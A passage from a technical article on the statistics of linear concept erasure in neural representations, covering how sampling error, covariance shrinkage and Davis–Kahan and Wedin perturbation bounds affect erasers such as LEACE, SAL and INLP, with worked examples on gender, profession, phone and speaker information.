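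CPCA differs slightly in using the class averages without first subtracting the overall mean, according to Naowarat and colleagues. For gender, the two averages then span a plane that contains δ̂ and one other direction. This would explain why CPCA leaves a little less gender information and does more damage. After CPCA removed gender, the error rate of a profession probe rose from 25.3% to 30.5%, compared with 26.5% after COV or LEACE.

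The ties confirm that the three methods share a leak, but they don't measure how much of it is sampling error. Accuracy, like AUROC, can exceed its baseline even when the class means are equal. The phone probes were also evaluated on different speakers from those in the fitting data.

MLR and LDA fail because they remove the classifier's weight directions rather than the mean difference. Even without sampling error, this can remove little of the concept. Suppose two independent coordinates have within-class standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the true mean difference is (2, 0.1). The separation is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. The best classifier weights, Σ⁻¹δ, are (2, 10), which point mostly along the second coordinate because its variance is small. Projecting out this direction leaves the first coordinate nearly intact, with a separation of 1.98. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC falls only from 0.94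 to 0.92, whereas projecting out the mean difference would lower it to 0.5.

LEACE uses the LDA direction to determine how much to subtract from a representation. The numerator of its fraction, δ̂ᵀS⁻¹x, is the linear discriminant score, so the part that LEACE subtracts should carry the concept exactly as well as the LDA direction does. Naowarat and colleagues also tested this by training probes on the extracted part alone. LEACE and LDA each reached 99.3% on gender and 76.0% on professions, and they reached 82.6% and 82.5% respectively on phones. COV, which does not use the covariance, reached only 76.6% on phones. Using the covariance thus raises phone accuracy on the extracted part by six points, while accuracy on what remains stays at 29.6%.

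### What an error in the covariance does affect

Whitening reduces the damage that erasure does to information other than the concept. Suppose two coordinates have unit variance within each class and a correlation of 0.9, and the classes differ only in the second. Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the first, 0.9x₁, which carries no information about the concept. The mean squared change within a class is 1 for mean projection and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for LEACE. A retrained probe gains nothing from the second coordinate under either method, but LEACE's smaller change helps a later layer of the network that relies on a value close to the original.

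*LEACE* compared the two approaches on whole language models by removing part-of-speech information from the input of every layer. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte before erasure, 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. LEACE gave the lower loss in all seven models tested. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the SAL version also lacked a bias term and earlier erasures had already changed the inputs to every layer after the first.

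Those experiments used about four million tokens to fit the erasers. With less data, the whitening step itself adds noise. Its size is easiest to calculate when the true covariance is the identity and the classes are Gaussian. Take the first axis along δ̂. LEACE leaves the other d − 1 coordinates alone and replaces the first with a prediction from them, as in the example above. The true prediction is zero, but a regression on d − 1 irrelevant variables produces coefficients whose squared length averages about (d − 1)/(n − d). In 768 dimensions the component that should vanish therefore has the following variance, compared with 1 for an ordinary direction:

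| Examples n | Spurious variance along δ̂ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

Mean projection adds no spurious component, so it alters the representation less when coordinates are uncorrelated and data is limited. The spurious component is a mixture of coordinates that a probe already has, so it gives a retrained probe no new information about the concept, but it acts as noise in the input to a later layer that stays fixed.

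The noise is worst when n is close to d. Below d something else happens. The fraction in the LEACE formula is, up to a constant factor, the least-squares prediction of the label from the representation. With fewer examples than dimensions, such a prediction usually fits every label in the sample perfectly, and for the i-th fitting example the fraction becomes zᵢ − p. The eraser then maps the example to

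xᵢ − (zᵢ − p)δ̂

This is the formula for oracle LEACE, a variant from the research group EleutherAI that uses each example's label to shift its class to the common mean. Ordinary LEACE has no label for a new example, so it subtracts a guess instead. The fitting data therefore understate both the damage and the leak, although LEACE still removes the line through δ̂.

Covariance error can also change a probe's results when the probe has a penalty on its weights or too few examples. In the two-coordinate example, mean projection leaves only x₁. LEACE leaves x₁ and 0.9x₁, and splitting the probe's weight between them can make the squared penalty for the same score 1.81 times smaller. A penalised probe therefore makes more use of any signal in x₁. The factor of 1.81 depends on the covariance estimate. If two erasers remove the same subspace but give different results, weakening the penalty and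 adding probe data should reduce the difference.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for a noisy covariance matrix is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, gives the Ledoit–Wolf version as

S_shrunk = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

where m is the average variance of the coordinates and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. Oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) uses the same mixture with another rule for ρ. In return for some bias, as scikit-learn's *Shrinkage covariance estimation* explains, the estimate varies less from sample to sample.

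EleutherAI's concept-erasure library, which implements LEACE, adopted shrinkage in June 2023. Nora Belrose, posting as norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, first announced a Ledoit–Wolf variant and then a switch to a rule that does not assume Gaussian data. Despite the title, the function in the post shrinks only the covariance of the representations. Its weight simplifies to

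ρ = (d/n) × m²/v

where v is the variance of the eigenvalues of S. If all true variances are equal, sampling noise alone spreads the eigenvalues by v ≈ m²d/n, so ρ is close to 1 and LEACE turns into mean projection. That is the right answer in this case, because there are no correlations to exploit.

A single high-variance direction can reduce the shrinkage weight to almost zero. In the 768-dimensional example where one direction has a standard deviation of 100, m is about 14 and v is about 130,000. At n = 1,000 the weight is roughly 0.1%, even though the covariance estimate for the other 767 directions is as noisy as before. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance first helps only if the high-variance direction lies along a coordinate axis.

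Shrinkage does not reduce the leak at any weight, because the removed line depends only on δ̂. Shrinking the cross-covariance by a constant factor would not help either, because it would shorten δ̂ without changing its direction. For the same reason, shrinkage preserves the guarantee on the fitting data. EleutherAI's guide to the library demonstrates this guarantee with an example in which a logistic regression trained on the erased fitting data (2,048 examples in 128 dimensions) ends up with weights below 0.0001. On new data, the strong-concept formula gives τ² = 4 × 127/2,048 = 0.25 for balanced classes and an AUROC of up to 0.64, with or without shrinkage.

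### An eraser that takes its direction from the covariance

One experiment seems to contradict this. Jin and colleagues erased information about whether a hand is touching an object from V-JEPA2 features of photographs, varying the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. After one erasure step, a probe reached a median AUROC of 0.838 with 200 examples and 0.639 with all 17,206. In a second dataset, of video frames at and just before the moment of touch, the AUROC fell from 0.844 with 500 examples to 0.722 with 11,564.

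Their eraser, which is not LEACE, uses the covariance S and the weights w of a logistic regression. It expresses the weights in whitened coordinates as S^(1/2)w, projects out that direction and undoes the whitening. A representation x goes to zero when S^(−1/2)x is a multiple of S^(1/2)w, which means that x is a multiple of Sw. An error in S therefore directly tilts the removed direction, Sw.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance is sensible because, for Gaussian classes, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ, and multiplying them by the exact covariance Σ gives δ, the right target. In a smaller version of the photograph experiment, removing the raw weights in one step left an AUROC of 0.827, while one step with an OAS covariance left 0.586. But shrinkage causes a problem here that it does not cause in LEACE. The direction becomes (1 − ρ)Sw + ρmw, which moves towards the raw weights as ρ grows,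 and ρ tends to be largest when data are scarce.

A rough calculation gives the size of the remaining effect. In whitened coordinates the ideal weights have length D. Multiplying them by a sample covariance adds noise with variance D²/n in each of the d − 1 directions across them, so

tan θ ≈ √((d − 1)/n)

The angle θ does not depend on D, so the leftover separation D sin θ keeps growing as the concept gets stronger. After mean projection or LEACE, this separation levels off at τ.

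Before erasure, Jin and colleagues' probes had reached an AUROC of 0.885 on the photographs and 0.944 on the video frames. With these as starting points and d = 1,024, the formula can be set against their measurements:

| Data | Covariance examples | AUROC calculated | AUROC measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 0.86 | 0.838 |
| Photographs | 17,206 | 0.61 | 0.639 |
| Video frames | 500 | 0.90 | 0.844 |
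| Video frames | 11,564 | 0.67 | 0.722 |

The calculation ignores shrinkage and any error in the weights, and it overestimates the fall in both datasets. Even so, noise in the covariance is large enough to account for most of what Jin and colleagues observed.

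## Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds applied to an eraser

The formulas so far give the typical tilt of the removed line, but an unlucky sample could tilt it much more. Statisticians usually bound such errors with two theorems that limit how far noise can rotate the leading directions of a matrix. Davis and Kahan proved one for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Wedin extended it to rectangular matrices in 1972. Both apply to erasers, but if the eraser removes everything the sample associates with the concept, a one-line argument gives a better bound on the leftover signal.

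### The two theorems

Let M be a symmetric matrix and M̂ a noisy version of it. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the angle θ between an eigenvector of M and the corresponding eigenvector of M̂. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2015), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a convenient form:

sin θ ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖ / gap

Here ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The gap is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue of M. *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same inequality holds for the largest principal angle between two subspaces if the gap separates the eigenvalues inside the true subspace from those outside it.

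The usual older form has no factor of 2, but it uses the gap between true and sample eigenvalues, which can be zero by chance. Yu and colleagues give an example with true eigenvalues 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 and sample eigenvalues 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21. For the middle three eigenvectors, the older theorem gives no bound because the sample eigenvalue 21 falls between 20 and 40. The factor of 2 comes from using a gap that depends only on the population eigenvalues.

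Wedin's theorem covers rectangular matrices, and the cross-covariance Ω is one, with d rows and a column for each label. Singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … take the place of eigenvalues. Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, states the original version. Slightly simplified, it bounds the largest angle between the top k left singular directions of Ω and those of Ω̂ by

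sin θ ≤ ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖ / (σₖ − σ̂ₖ₊₁)

provided the denominator is positive. This gap is again a mixture of true and estimated quantities. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version with only true singular values, 2‖Ω̂ − Ω‖/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁), which requires the error to be below 29% of the gap. If Ω has rank k, then σₖ₊₁ is zero and the bound becomes 2‖Ω̂ − Ω‖/σₖ, the form in *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026).

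### What error and gap mean for a concept

The error ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖ is the largest error in the sample covariance between the labels and any single direction in representation space. It depends on the number of examples and the spread of the representations. The gap is the difference between the smallest singular value among the directions the eraser removes and the largest among those it leaves. When the eraser removes the full span of Ω, the remaining directions should have no covariance with the concept, so the gap is the smallest nonzero singular value of Ω.

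The matrix for a binary concept has one column and one singular value, p(1 − p)‖δ‖. The gap is therefore the concept strength ‖δ‖ times p(1 − p), a factor that also multiplies the error and so cancels in the ratio of error to gap. A strong concept has a large gap and a well-determined direction.

Using the Davis–Kahan theorem instead requires a symmetric matrix. The natural choice is ΩΩᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of Ω. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Ω, so the gap for a binary concept is the squared strength. The squaring makes the bound looser.

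### From the theorems to a number of labels

Neither theorem involves the sample size n, which enters through a separate bound on the error. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound for a sample covariance matrix. If the data have light tails, like those of a Gaussian, the error is at most about C√(d/n) times the norm of the true covariance matrix, with high probability. This bound can be applied to an eraser by appending the labels to each representation, which makes the cross-covariance an off-diagonal block of the joint covariance matrix. The error in a block can't exceed the error in the whole matrix.

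This establishes the rate √(d/n), but the constant C is unspecified, so it gives no label count. For Gaussian classes an explicit bound is easy to derive. In whitened coordinates the noise vector ξ in the estimated mean difference has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/(np(1 − p)). A standard inequality for the length of a Gaussian vector gives

‖ξ‖ ≤ (√d + t)/√(np(1 − p))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−t²/2). Setting t = 3 makes this about 99%. High dimension helps here, because √d is already 28 for d = 768, and adding 3 raises the bound by only 11%.

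Dividing by the concept strength D gives a bound on the sine of the tilt, for reasons given below. To keep that sine under a chosen value s, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ (√d + t)²/(s²D²p(1 − p))

The number of labels needed grows almost in proportion to d and falls with the square of the concept strength. With 768 dimensions, balanced classes and D = 2, keeping the tilt below 20 degrees at t = 3 requires about 8,100 labels. If the tilt only needs to be 20 degrees typically, 5,800 are enough. Using a theorem with a factor of 2 in front of the error quadruples the 8,100 to about 32,000.

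The 99% figure depends on the light tails. Fan and colleagues warn that this condition is impossible to validate when there are tens of thousands of variables. If we assume only finite variances, Markov's inequality still bounds the noise. But at 99% confidence, that bound is ten times the typical length, so the required number of labels is 100 times the typical number.

### A test in 1,024 dimensions

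The 1,024-dimensional simulation by Jin and colleagues shows how loose each bound is. With 8,000 balanced labels, the ratio ε of the noise's length to that of the signal (the true mean difference) is 0.448. The signal and noise form a right triangle, so the typical sine is ε/√(1 + ε²) = 0.41.

The simplest bound on the sine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors is ε, the length of the error divided by the length of the signal. For an error of a given length, this angle is largest when the error is perpendicular to the estimate, and its sine then equals ε. Wedin's original inequality gives the same bound. A sample with one column has no second singular value, so the denominator is the full length of the signal.

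For the eigenvector route, rescale the true mean difference to length 1 and restrict attention to the plane that contains signal and noise. The estimate is (1, ε), and the error in the symmetric matrix is

[0, ε; ε, ε²]

with a semicolon between the rows. Its largest eigenvalue is (ε² + √(ε⁴ + 4ε²))/2 = 0.56. The gap is 1, so the bound on the sine is 1.12. No sine exceeds 1, so this bound contains no information.

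| Labels n | Typical sine | Noise length over signal length (Wedin's original) | Wedin with a factor of 2 | Eigenvector route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 2.77 |
| 8,000 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 80,000 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The eigenvector bound drops below 1 only when ε² is less than 1/6, which requires about 9,600 labels. With that many labels, the typical tilt is already down to 22 degrees. The figures are based on typical noise lengths, not simulated samples.

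Yu and colleagues also extend their result to singular vectors, with 2(2σ₁ + ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖)‖Ω̂ − Ω‖ in the numerator and squared singular values in the denominator. At 8,000 labels this bound is 2.19 if the singular value after the last nonzero one is taken to be zero. The printed theorem sets the square of that value to −∞, which would make the bound zero for any full-rank eraser, however noisy the sample. That can't be right, because noise tilts the removed line.

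These angles are Euclidean. In whitened coordinates, ε falls to 0.27, the typical sine is 0.26, and the eigenvector bound is 0.62. The bound is now informative, though still more than twice the typical sine.

### Why the eigenvector bound is loose

The theorem has to cover the worst perturbation of a given size. Yu and colleagues construct one with diagonal matrices. It lowers the eigenvalue of interest from 3 to 2 and raises the next one from 1 to slightly more than 2, which reverses their order. An error barely larger than half the gap therefore rotates the estimated subspace by 90 degrees, so the factor of 2 is the best possible constant for arbitrary perturbations.

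Sampling noise in a mean difference can't make another eigenvalue overtake the leading one, because the estimated matrix comes from one vector and has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The noise is also almost perpendicular to the signal, so it makes the estimated vector longer. At 8,000 labels, this typically raises the leading eigenvalue by 20%, whereas the worst perturbation lowers it.

Eldridge, Belkin and Wang (2017), in *Unperturbed*, describe the same effect for other random matrices. If a symmetric N × N noise matrix has independent standard Gaussian entries, its operator norm is of order √N. Its size along one fixed direction, which determines how far a leading eigenvalue shifts, is only of order √(log N). In their simulated networks, the eigenvalue moved much less than the classical bound allows, but the eigenvector's error in Euclidean norm was close to the Davis–Kahan prediction. The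 eraser example fits this pattern, since the typical sine and the bound both shrink as 1/√n and differ mainly by a constant factor.

The constants can be worse with several directions. Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in 200 dimensions, with ten directions that had twice the variance of the rest. The square root of the sum of the ten squared sines had a median of 1.80. Their bound on it had a median of 7.30 and the older one had a median of 376, and in 25 of the 100 datasets the older one gave no bound. This root can't exceed √10 ≈ 3.16, so in a typical dataset neither bound ruled out any possible value.

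An estimated subspace can be accurate even when the bound on its error is uninformative. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (2026) uses the ratio of error to gap to test whether an estimated subspace can be trusted, and concludes that at a ratio of one half or more, "the direction is not identifiable at this precision". This is too strong for an eraser. In the simulation with 8,000 labels, the ratio is 0.56, which is too high for the theorem to give an informative bound, but the eraser still typically removes 93% of the squared mean difference in whitened coordinates.

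### A bound that needs no gap

The leftover signal can be bounded without any angle. As with the mean difference earlier, an eraser that removes the full span of the estimated cross-covariance satisfies P̂Ω̂ = 0, so

P̂Ω = P̂(Ω − Ω̂)

An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer. Therefore

‖P̂Ω‖ ≤ ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖

The cross-covariance that remains after erasure is at most the estimation error in norm. This bound holds for every sample, any number of labels and any concept strength, with no condition on the singular values. Taking norms turns the argument behind He and colleagues' order-of-magnitude estimate into a guarantee.

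For a binary concept in whitened coordinates, the bound follows from elementary geometry. The leftover separation D′ is the distance from the tip of the true mean difference to the line spanned by the estimated one. The tip of the estimate lies on that line, at distance ‖ξ‖ from the true tip, so D′ ≤ ‖ξ‖. Dividing by D gives the bound on the sine used above. The result applies to mean projection, SAL and LEACE, since all three remove this line.

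The two ways of bounding the leftover separation compare as follows in the 1,024-dimensional example with 8,000 labels. The AUROC values again use the Gaussian formula Φ(D′/√2).

| Method | Leftover separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Typical value | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gap-free bound, typical noise | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gap-free bound, 99% confidence | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Eigenvector bound on the angle, times D | 1.64 | 0.88 |

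The gap-free bound also adds little to the number of labels needed. Holding the AUROC at 0.55 in 768 dimensions with balanced classes takes about 97,000 labels by the typical-case formula. A 99% guarantee takes (√768 + 3)² × 4/0.0316 ≈ 119,000, or 23% more. The concept strength D doesn't appear in this calculation, so one can choose a sample size without knowing it. For a weak concept the bound may exceed D, but erasure can't increase the separation.

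With several concept directions, the detour through angles becomes much more expensive. It first bounds the largest sine by ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖/σᵣ, where σᵣ is the smallest nonzero singular value, and then multiplies by the largest, σ₁, to get back to an amount of signal. The result is

‖P̂Ω‖ ≤ (σ₁/σᵣ) × ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖

and versions with a factor of 2 double it. Suppose a concept has two directions with singular values 0.4 and 0.04, and the estimation error is 0.02. The gap-free bound on the remaining cross-covariance is 0.02. Wedin's original inequality allows a sine of 0.5, which gives 0.2, ten times as much. With the extra factor of 2 the sine could be 1, and the bound permits the eraser to remove nothing.

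Bounding the remaining signal through the subspace angle is loose because it combines the worst angle with the strongest signal. In practice, the poorly estimated direction is the weak one, so failing to remove it leaves little signal behind. The strong direction carries most of the signal, but the sample also determines it more accurately, as with a strong binary concept.

### When the gap is needed

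The gap-free bound doesn't give the angle, which a researcher needs in order to tell whether two layers of a network encode gender along the same direction. For the earlier weak concept, with D = 0.5 and 1,000 labels in 768 dimensions, the estimated direction is about 74 degrees from the true one. Any eraser built on that estimate leaves a separation of at most 0.5, but the estimate is useless as a description of how the network encodes the concept.

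The gap also matters when the eraser removes only the top k directions of a concept that has more. Then P̂Ω̂ is no longer zero, and the amount left is at most σ̂ₖ₊₁ + ‖Ω̂ − Ω‖. This bound doesn't depend on the gap, but whether the top k directions in the sample match those in the population depends on the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. If the two are equal, the population has no unique set of top k directions, and which set the eraser removes is arbitrary.

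For this case there are sharper theorems that exploit the randomness of the noise. Wang proves one that covers noise of any structure. Let Ω have rank r, write E = Ω̂ − Ω, and let the columns of U and V be the r left and right singular vectors of Ω. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − η, both ‖E‖ ≤ B and ‖UᵀEV‖ ≤ L, and that the gap g = σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is at least 2L. Then with the same probability, for k < r,

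sin θ ≤ 2√k (L/g + 2B²/(gσₖ)) + 2B/σₖ

where θ is the largest angle between the true and estimated top-k subspaces. The full noise B is no longer divided by the gap alone. Only L is, and L measures the noise within the concept's own directions.

How much this helps depends on the shape of the matrix. Naowarat and colleagues studied biographies represented in 768 dimensions and labeled with 28 professions. If the noise entries are independent Gaussians with unit variance, which is a simplification, the whole noise matrix has a norm of about √768 + √28 ≈ 33. The cross-covariance of 28 classes has rank at most 27, so UᵀEV is a 27 × 27 matrix with a norm of about 2√27 ≈ 10. If the top singular value is 1,000 and the next is 850, Wedin's bound with a factor of 2 gives 0.44 for the top direction and Wang's gives 0.23.

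The gain is larger when the matrix has many rows and many columns. Bhardwaj and Vu (2023), in *Matrix Perturbation*, consider an N × N matrix of fixed rank with entries of ordinary size and add standard Gaussian noise. The classical theorem is useful only if the gap grows at least as fast as √N. An earlier version for random noise, by O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, needs a gap of only about √(log N). An eraser's cross-covariance has only one column per concept label, so it is far from this setting.

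When k equals r, every term containing the gap disappears from Wang's bound, leaving 2B/σᵣ, which is Wedin's bound. For a full-rank eraser, Wang's theorem therefore gives no improvement even though it uses the randomness of the noise, and the gap-free bound is still the better guarantee on the signal.

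## Concepts that need more than one direction

An eraser for a concept with c classes has to make the c class averages equal. If class j has average representation μⱼ and makes up a share pⱼ of the examples, and μ is the overall average, then the cross-covariance column for class j is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). These columns sum to zero, so they span at most c − 1 dimensions. To erase the distinction between three languages, for example, an eraser needs to remove at most two dimensions.

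### One angle for each direction

In whitened coordinates, sampling noise is equally large in all c − 1 dimensions, whatever the class sizes. This follows from multiplying each deviation μⱼ − μ by √pⱼ, which changes its length but not the space the deviations span. The average of class j comes from npⱼ examples, so its error has variance 1/(npⱼ) in each coordinate, which the multiplication changes to 1/n for every class. Subtracting the overall average cancels the noise in one combination of the classes and leaves it unchanged in the other c − 1.

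The strength of the signal does vary. A singular value decomposition of the rescaled deviations splits the concept into orthogonal directions with strengths a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …, and the noise across each of them has an expected squared length of about d/n. Multiplying both squares by 4 gives them the units of a balanced binary concept, Dᵢ² = 4aᵢ² and τ² ≈ 4d/n. If c is much smaller than d, the noise vectors for different directions are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the concept, so each direction forms its own right triangle:

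sin²θᵢ ≈ τ²/(Dᵢ² + τ²)

The angles θᵢ are the principal angles between the true and the removed subspace. (This extends the earlier derivation for one direction and does not come from a published theorem.)

Suppose a speech model encodes speech from British and American men and women, in four groups of equal size. The squared separation is 7.0 for gender and 0.5 for accent. With 1,024 dimensions and 8,000 independent examples, τ² is 0.51. Then sin²θ is 0.51/7.51 = 0.068 for gender and 0.51/1.01 = 0.51 for accent.

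| Direction | Squared separation | Angle | Share removed | Squared separation left | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7.0 | 15° | 93% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Accent | 0.5 | 45° | 49% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The eraser removes 90% of the total squared separation but only half of the part that encodes accent, so it achieves little for someone who cares only about accent. With four times as many labels, the share removed rises to 98% for gender and 80% for accent.

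The largest principal angle is a poor summary of this eraser. It is 45 degrees here, but it would approach 90 if the model barely encoded accent, which would be the most harmless case.

A rare class also produces a weak direction, because the factor √pⱼ shrinks its deviation. How well two classes can be told apart after erasure depends on the number of examples in each. If both classes are distinct enough for the strong-concept limit to apply, the squared distance left between their averages is about the number of remaining dimensions times the sum of their error variances. For 40 equally common classes in 768 dimensions, holding the AUROC between any two of them at 0.55 takes about 46,000 independent examples per class, close to the figure for a binary concept, and 1.8 million in total.

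### Where to cut off the rank

LEACE removes the whole span of the sample cross-covariance, so the user does not choose a rank. SAL lets the user remove fewer directions. Shao and colleagues set a threshold α and remove k directions, where k is the smallest number for which σ₁/σₖ₊₁ exceeds α. Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and σₖ₊₁ is the largest whose direction is kept.

Coding the four groups of speakers as four classes allows a third direction, which encodes whether the accents differ more among men than among women. If they don't, its true strength is zero. Noise adds about 0.51 to every squared singular value, so the squared sample values become 7.51, 1.01 and 0.51. The largest singular value is then 2.7 times the second and 3.8 times the third. Under such a rule, a threshold of 2 removes only gender, a threshold of 3 removes gender and accent, and a threshold of 4 removes all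 three directions.

If the eraser stops after removing the gender direction, accent keeps its full squared separation of 0.5. Removing the second direction too would reduce this to 0.25. The third direction is close to a random line, so removing it as well would delete about a thousandth of any other information in the 1,024-dimensional space. With so few directions, removing one too many is a much smaller error than removing one too few.

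The choice hardly matters for a concept direction well below the noise. If a direction had a squared separation of 0.05 at the same noise level, removing it would eliminate 9% of the squared separation, or 0.0045.

With a threshold relative to σ₁, whether accent is removed depends on how strongly gender is separated. If gender had a squared separation of 28, its singular value would be 5.3 times that of accent, and a threshold of 3 would leave accent in place. Comparing each singular value with the noise level τ would avoid this problem.

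Singular values also depend on the scale of the coordinates. For example, the class averages might lie 2 apart along one concept direction, with a within-class standard deviation of 1, and 0.1 apart along another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second direction has a singular value 20 times smaller, so a threshold of 10 would leave it unerased. But its class averages are 5 standard deviations apart, and a probe could use it to distinguish the classes with an AUROC above 0.999. A truncated version of LEACE would rank the second direction first because it ranks directions in whitened coordinates.

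In Shao and colleagues' experiment on gender in word vectors, the direction with the smaller singular value apparently carried the whole concept. Removing the top direction left a linear classifier at 100% accuracy, and removing the top two reduced it to 50.2%. This can't happen with centred data and two classes, because the cross-covariance matrix then has rank one. Probably neither the vectors nor the labels were centred. In that case the matrix spans both class averages, and its first direction can mostly follow what the two averages have in common.

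When singular values are tied, any cut-off between them is arbitrary. If c equally common classes are all equally far apart, their c − 1 singular values are identical, and removing k of the directions leaves (c − 1 − k)/(c − 1) of the squared separation. Which class distinctions remain depends on sampling noise. Jin and colleagues note that picking one vector from a tied subspace requires an additional rule, whereas removing the whole subspace gives the same result in any basis. Near-ties also make the choice of directions sensitive to noise, so the eigengap matters for truncated erasers.

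Removing more directions than are needed to erase a concept gradually damages the other information in a representation. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, measured both the removal and the damage. They tried to remove language from 384-dimensional representations of summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Most of their erasers used no language labels, and the simplest removed the principal directions, in which the documents varied most. To measure how useful the representations remained, they counted how often a summary's counterpart in another language appeared among its ten nearest documents.

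| Directions removed | AUROC for language, held-out documents | Counterpart in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 49% |
| 1 principal direction | 0.906 | 90% |
| 2 principal directions | 0.634 | 97% |
| 22–23 principal directions | 0.600 | 88% |
| 2 directions, LEACE with language labels | 0.577 | 97% |

In this collection, the first two principal directions covered 99% of the plane that the three languages span. Removing only one left much of the language signal. Removing about twenty more directions lowered the AUROC by another 0.034 and retrieval by nine points, but the result was still worse than that of LEACE with two directions.

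The order of the directions matters even more when the concept does not lie along the directions in which the data vary most. In MiniLM embeddings of US Supreme Court summaries from three sources, the first two principal directions covered only 27% of the source subspace. Removing about 20 principal directions left an AUROC of 0.789, while LEACE left 0.611 after removing at most two directions.

### When the classes are a sample too

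For concepts such as speaker, face or author, the classes in the fitting data are a sample of all possible classes, and the number of classes in that sample limits what an eraser can learn. New recordings usually contain new speakers, for example, whereas a phone recogniser distinguishes the same 39 phones in every recording.

Suppose the average representations of speakers vary equally in r directions. The differences among c speakers' averages span at most c − 1 dimensions, so the removed subspace contains, on average, at most (c − 1)/r of the squared length of a new speaker's deviation from the overall average. With 40 speakers and r = 200, that is about 20%. Real speakers differ more in some directions than in others, so a small sample captures more than this calculation suggests, but finding the missing directions requires more speakers.

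The HuBERT experiment by Naowarat and colleagues tests this by fitting LEACE on 40 speakers and probing on 40 others. The probe identified the correct speaker for 79.9% of frames before erasure and 54.4% after. Removing 40 random directions instead left accuracy at 77.4%, so the directions fitted on the first 40 speakers captured some of the differences between other voices, but far from enough to erase speaker identity.

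When they fitted the eraser to the probe's own training data, accuracy fell to 2.7%, the same as always naming the most frequent speaker. (In one of their tables, the rows for these two set-ups seem to have swapped columns; 54.4% comes from their other table, and 2.7% matches their text.) The gap between 2.7% and 54.4% overstates the effect of changing speakers, because fitting the eraser and training the probe on the same data guarantees chance performance algebraically. A cleaner test would fit the eraser to separate recordings of the probe's 40 speakers, which would add sampling error without changing the classes.

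A third set-up used 1,172 speakers, again different from those in the test. The averages of that many speakers can span all 768 dimensions of the representation, and removing the full span would reduce every frame to the same point. The eraser therefore needs a cut-off on how many directions it removes, so the speaker averages are no longer guaranteed to be equal, even in the fitting data.

| Speakers in the fitting data | Directions removed | Speaker accuracy | Phone error after erasure |
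|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 40 | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,172 | 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 1,172 | 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 1,172 | 200 | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| 1,172 | 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 1,172 | 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |
| 1,172 | 768 | 2.7% | 92.1% |

With the number of directions fixed at 40, increasing the number of speakers from 40 to 1,172 lowers speaker accuracy by about 15 points, because the larger sample gives a better estimate of the directions in which speakers in general differ most. Removing 200 directions instead of 40 lowers speaker accuracy by another 24 points and raises the phone error by less than one point. The trade-off steadily worsens after that, and between 500 and 700 directions, speaker accuracy falls by three points while the phone error more than doubles.

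Phones can still be identified after many directions are removed because the representation is highly redundant. A probe identifies phones with about 70% accuracy from the 500 removed directions alone, and with 83% accuracy from the remaining 268. Speaker information has no such clear boundary in these experiments. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended list of classes, such as faces or the world's languages.

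An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in CPC, a speech model with 512-dimensional representations. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, averaged the frames of each speaker and removed the principal directions of those averages. With 57 directions from 251 speakers, a probe still identified 40 new speakers with 34% accuracy. With 40 directions computed from the new speakers' own recordings, it reached 18%. (Those recordings included the probe's training and test data, so this comparison also favours the eraser that had seen the speakers.)

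Liu and colleagues also varied how many directions they erased, estimating them from the 251 speakers. Erasure helped with phones up to about 50 directions. After that, speaker accuracy fell only slowly and the remaining representation became worse at distinguishing phones. They concluded that many of the lower components "appear to be overfitting". At 57 directions, the error in matching sounds across speakers was still lower than before erasure, at 3.8% compared with 4.1%.

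### Erasers that continue until a probe fails

Iterative erasers such as INLP don't need a rank in advance. Researchers have interpreted the number of rounds before the probe fails as the number of dimensions a concept occupies, but sampling error can considerably inflate the number of rounds.

Consider an iterative eraser that applies mean projection to a fresh sample of n labels in every round. The first round leaves a separation D′ with 1/D′² ≈ 1/D² + 1/τ². In the second round, this leftover takes the place of the original concept and the noise is as large as before, which adds another 1/τ². After m rounds,

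1/D′² ≈ 1/D² + m/τ²

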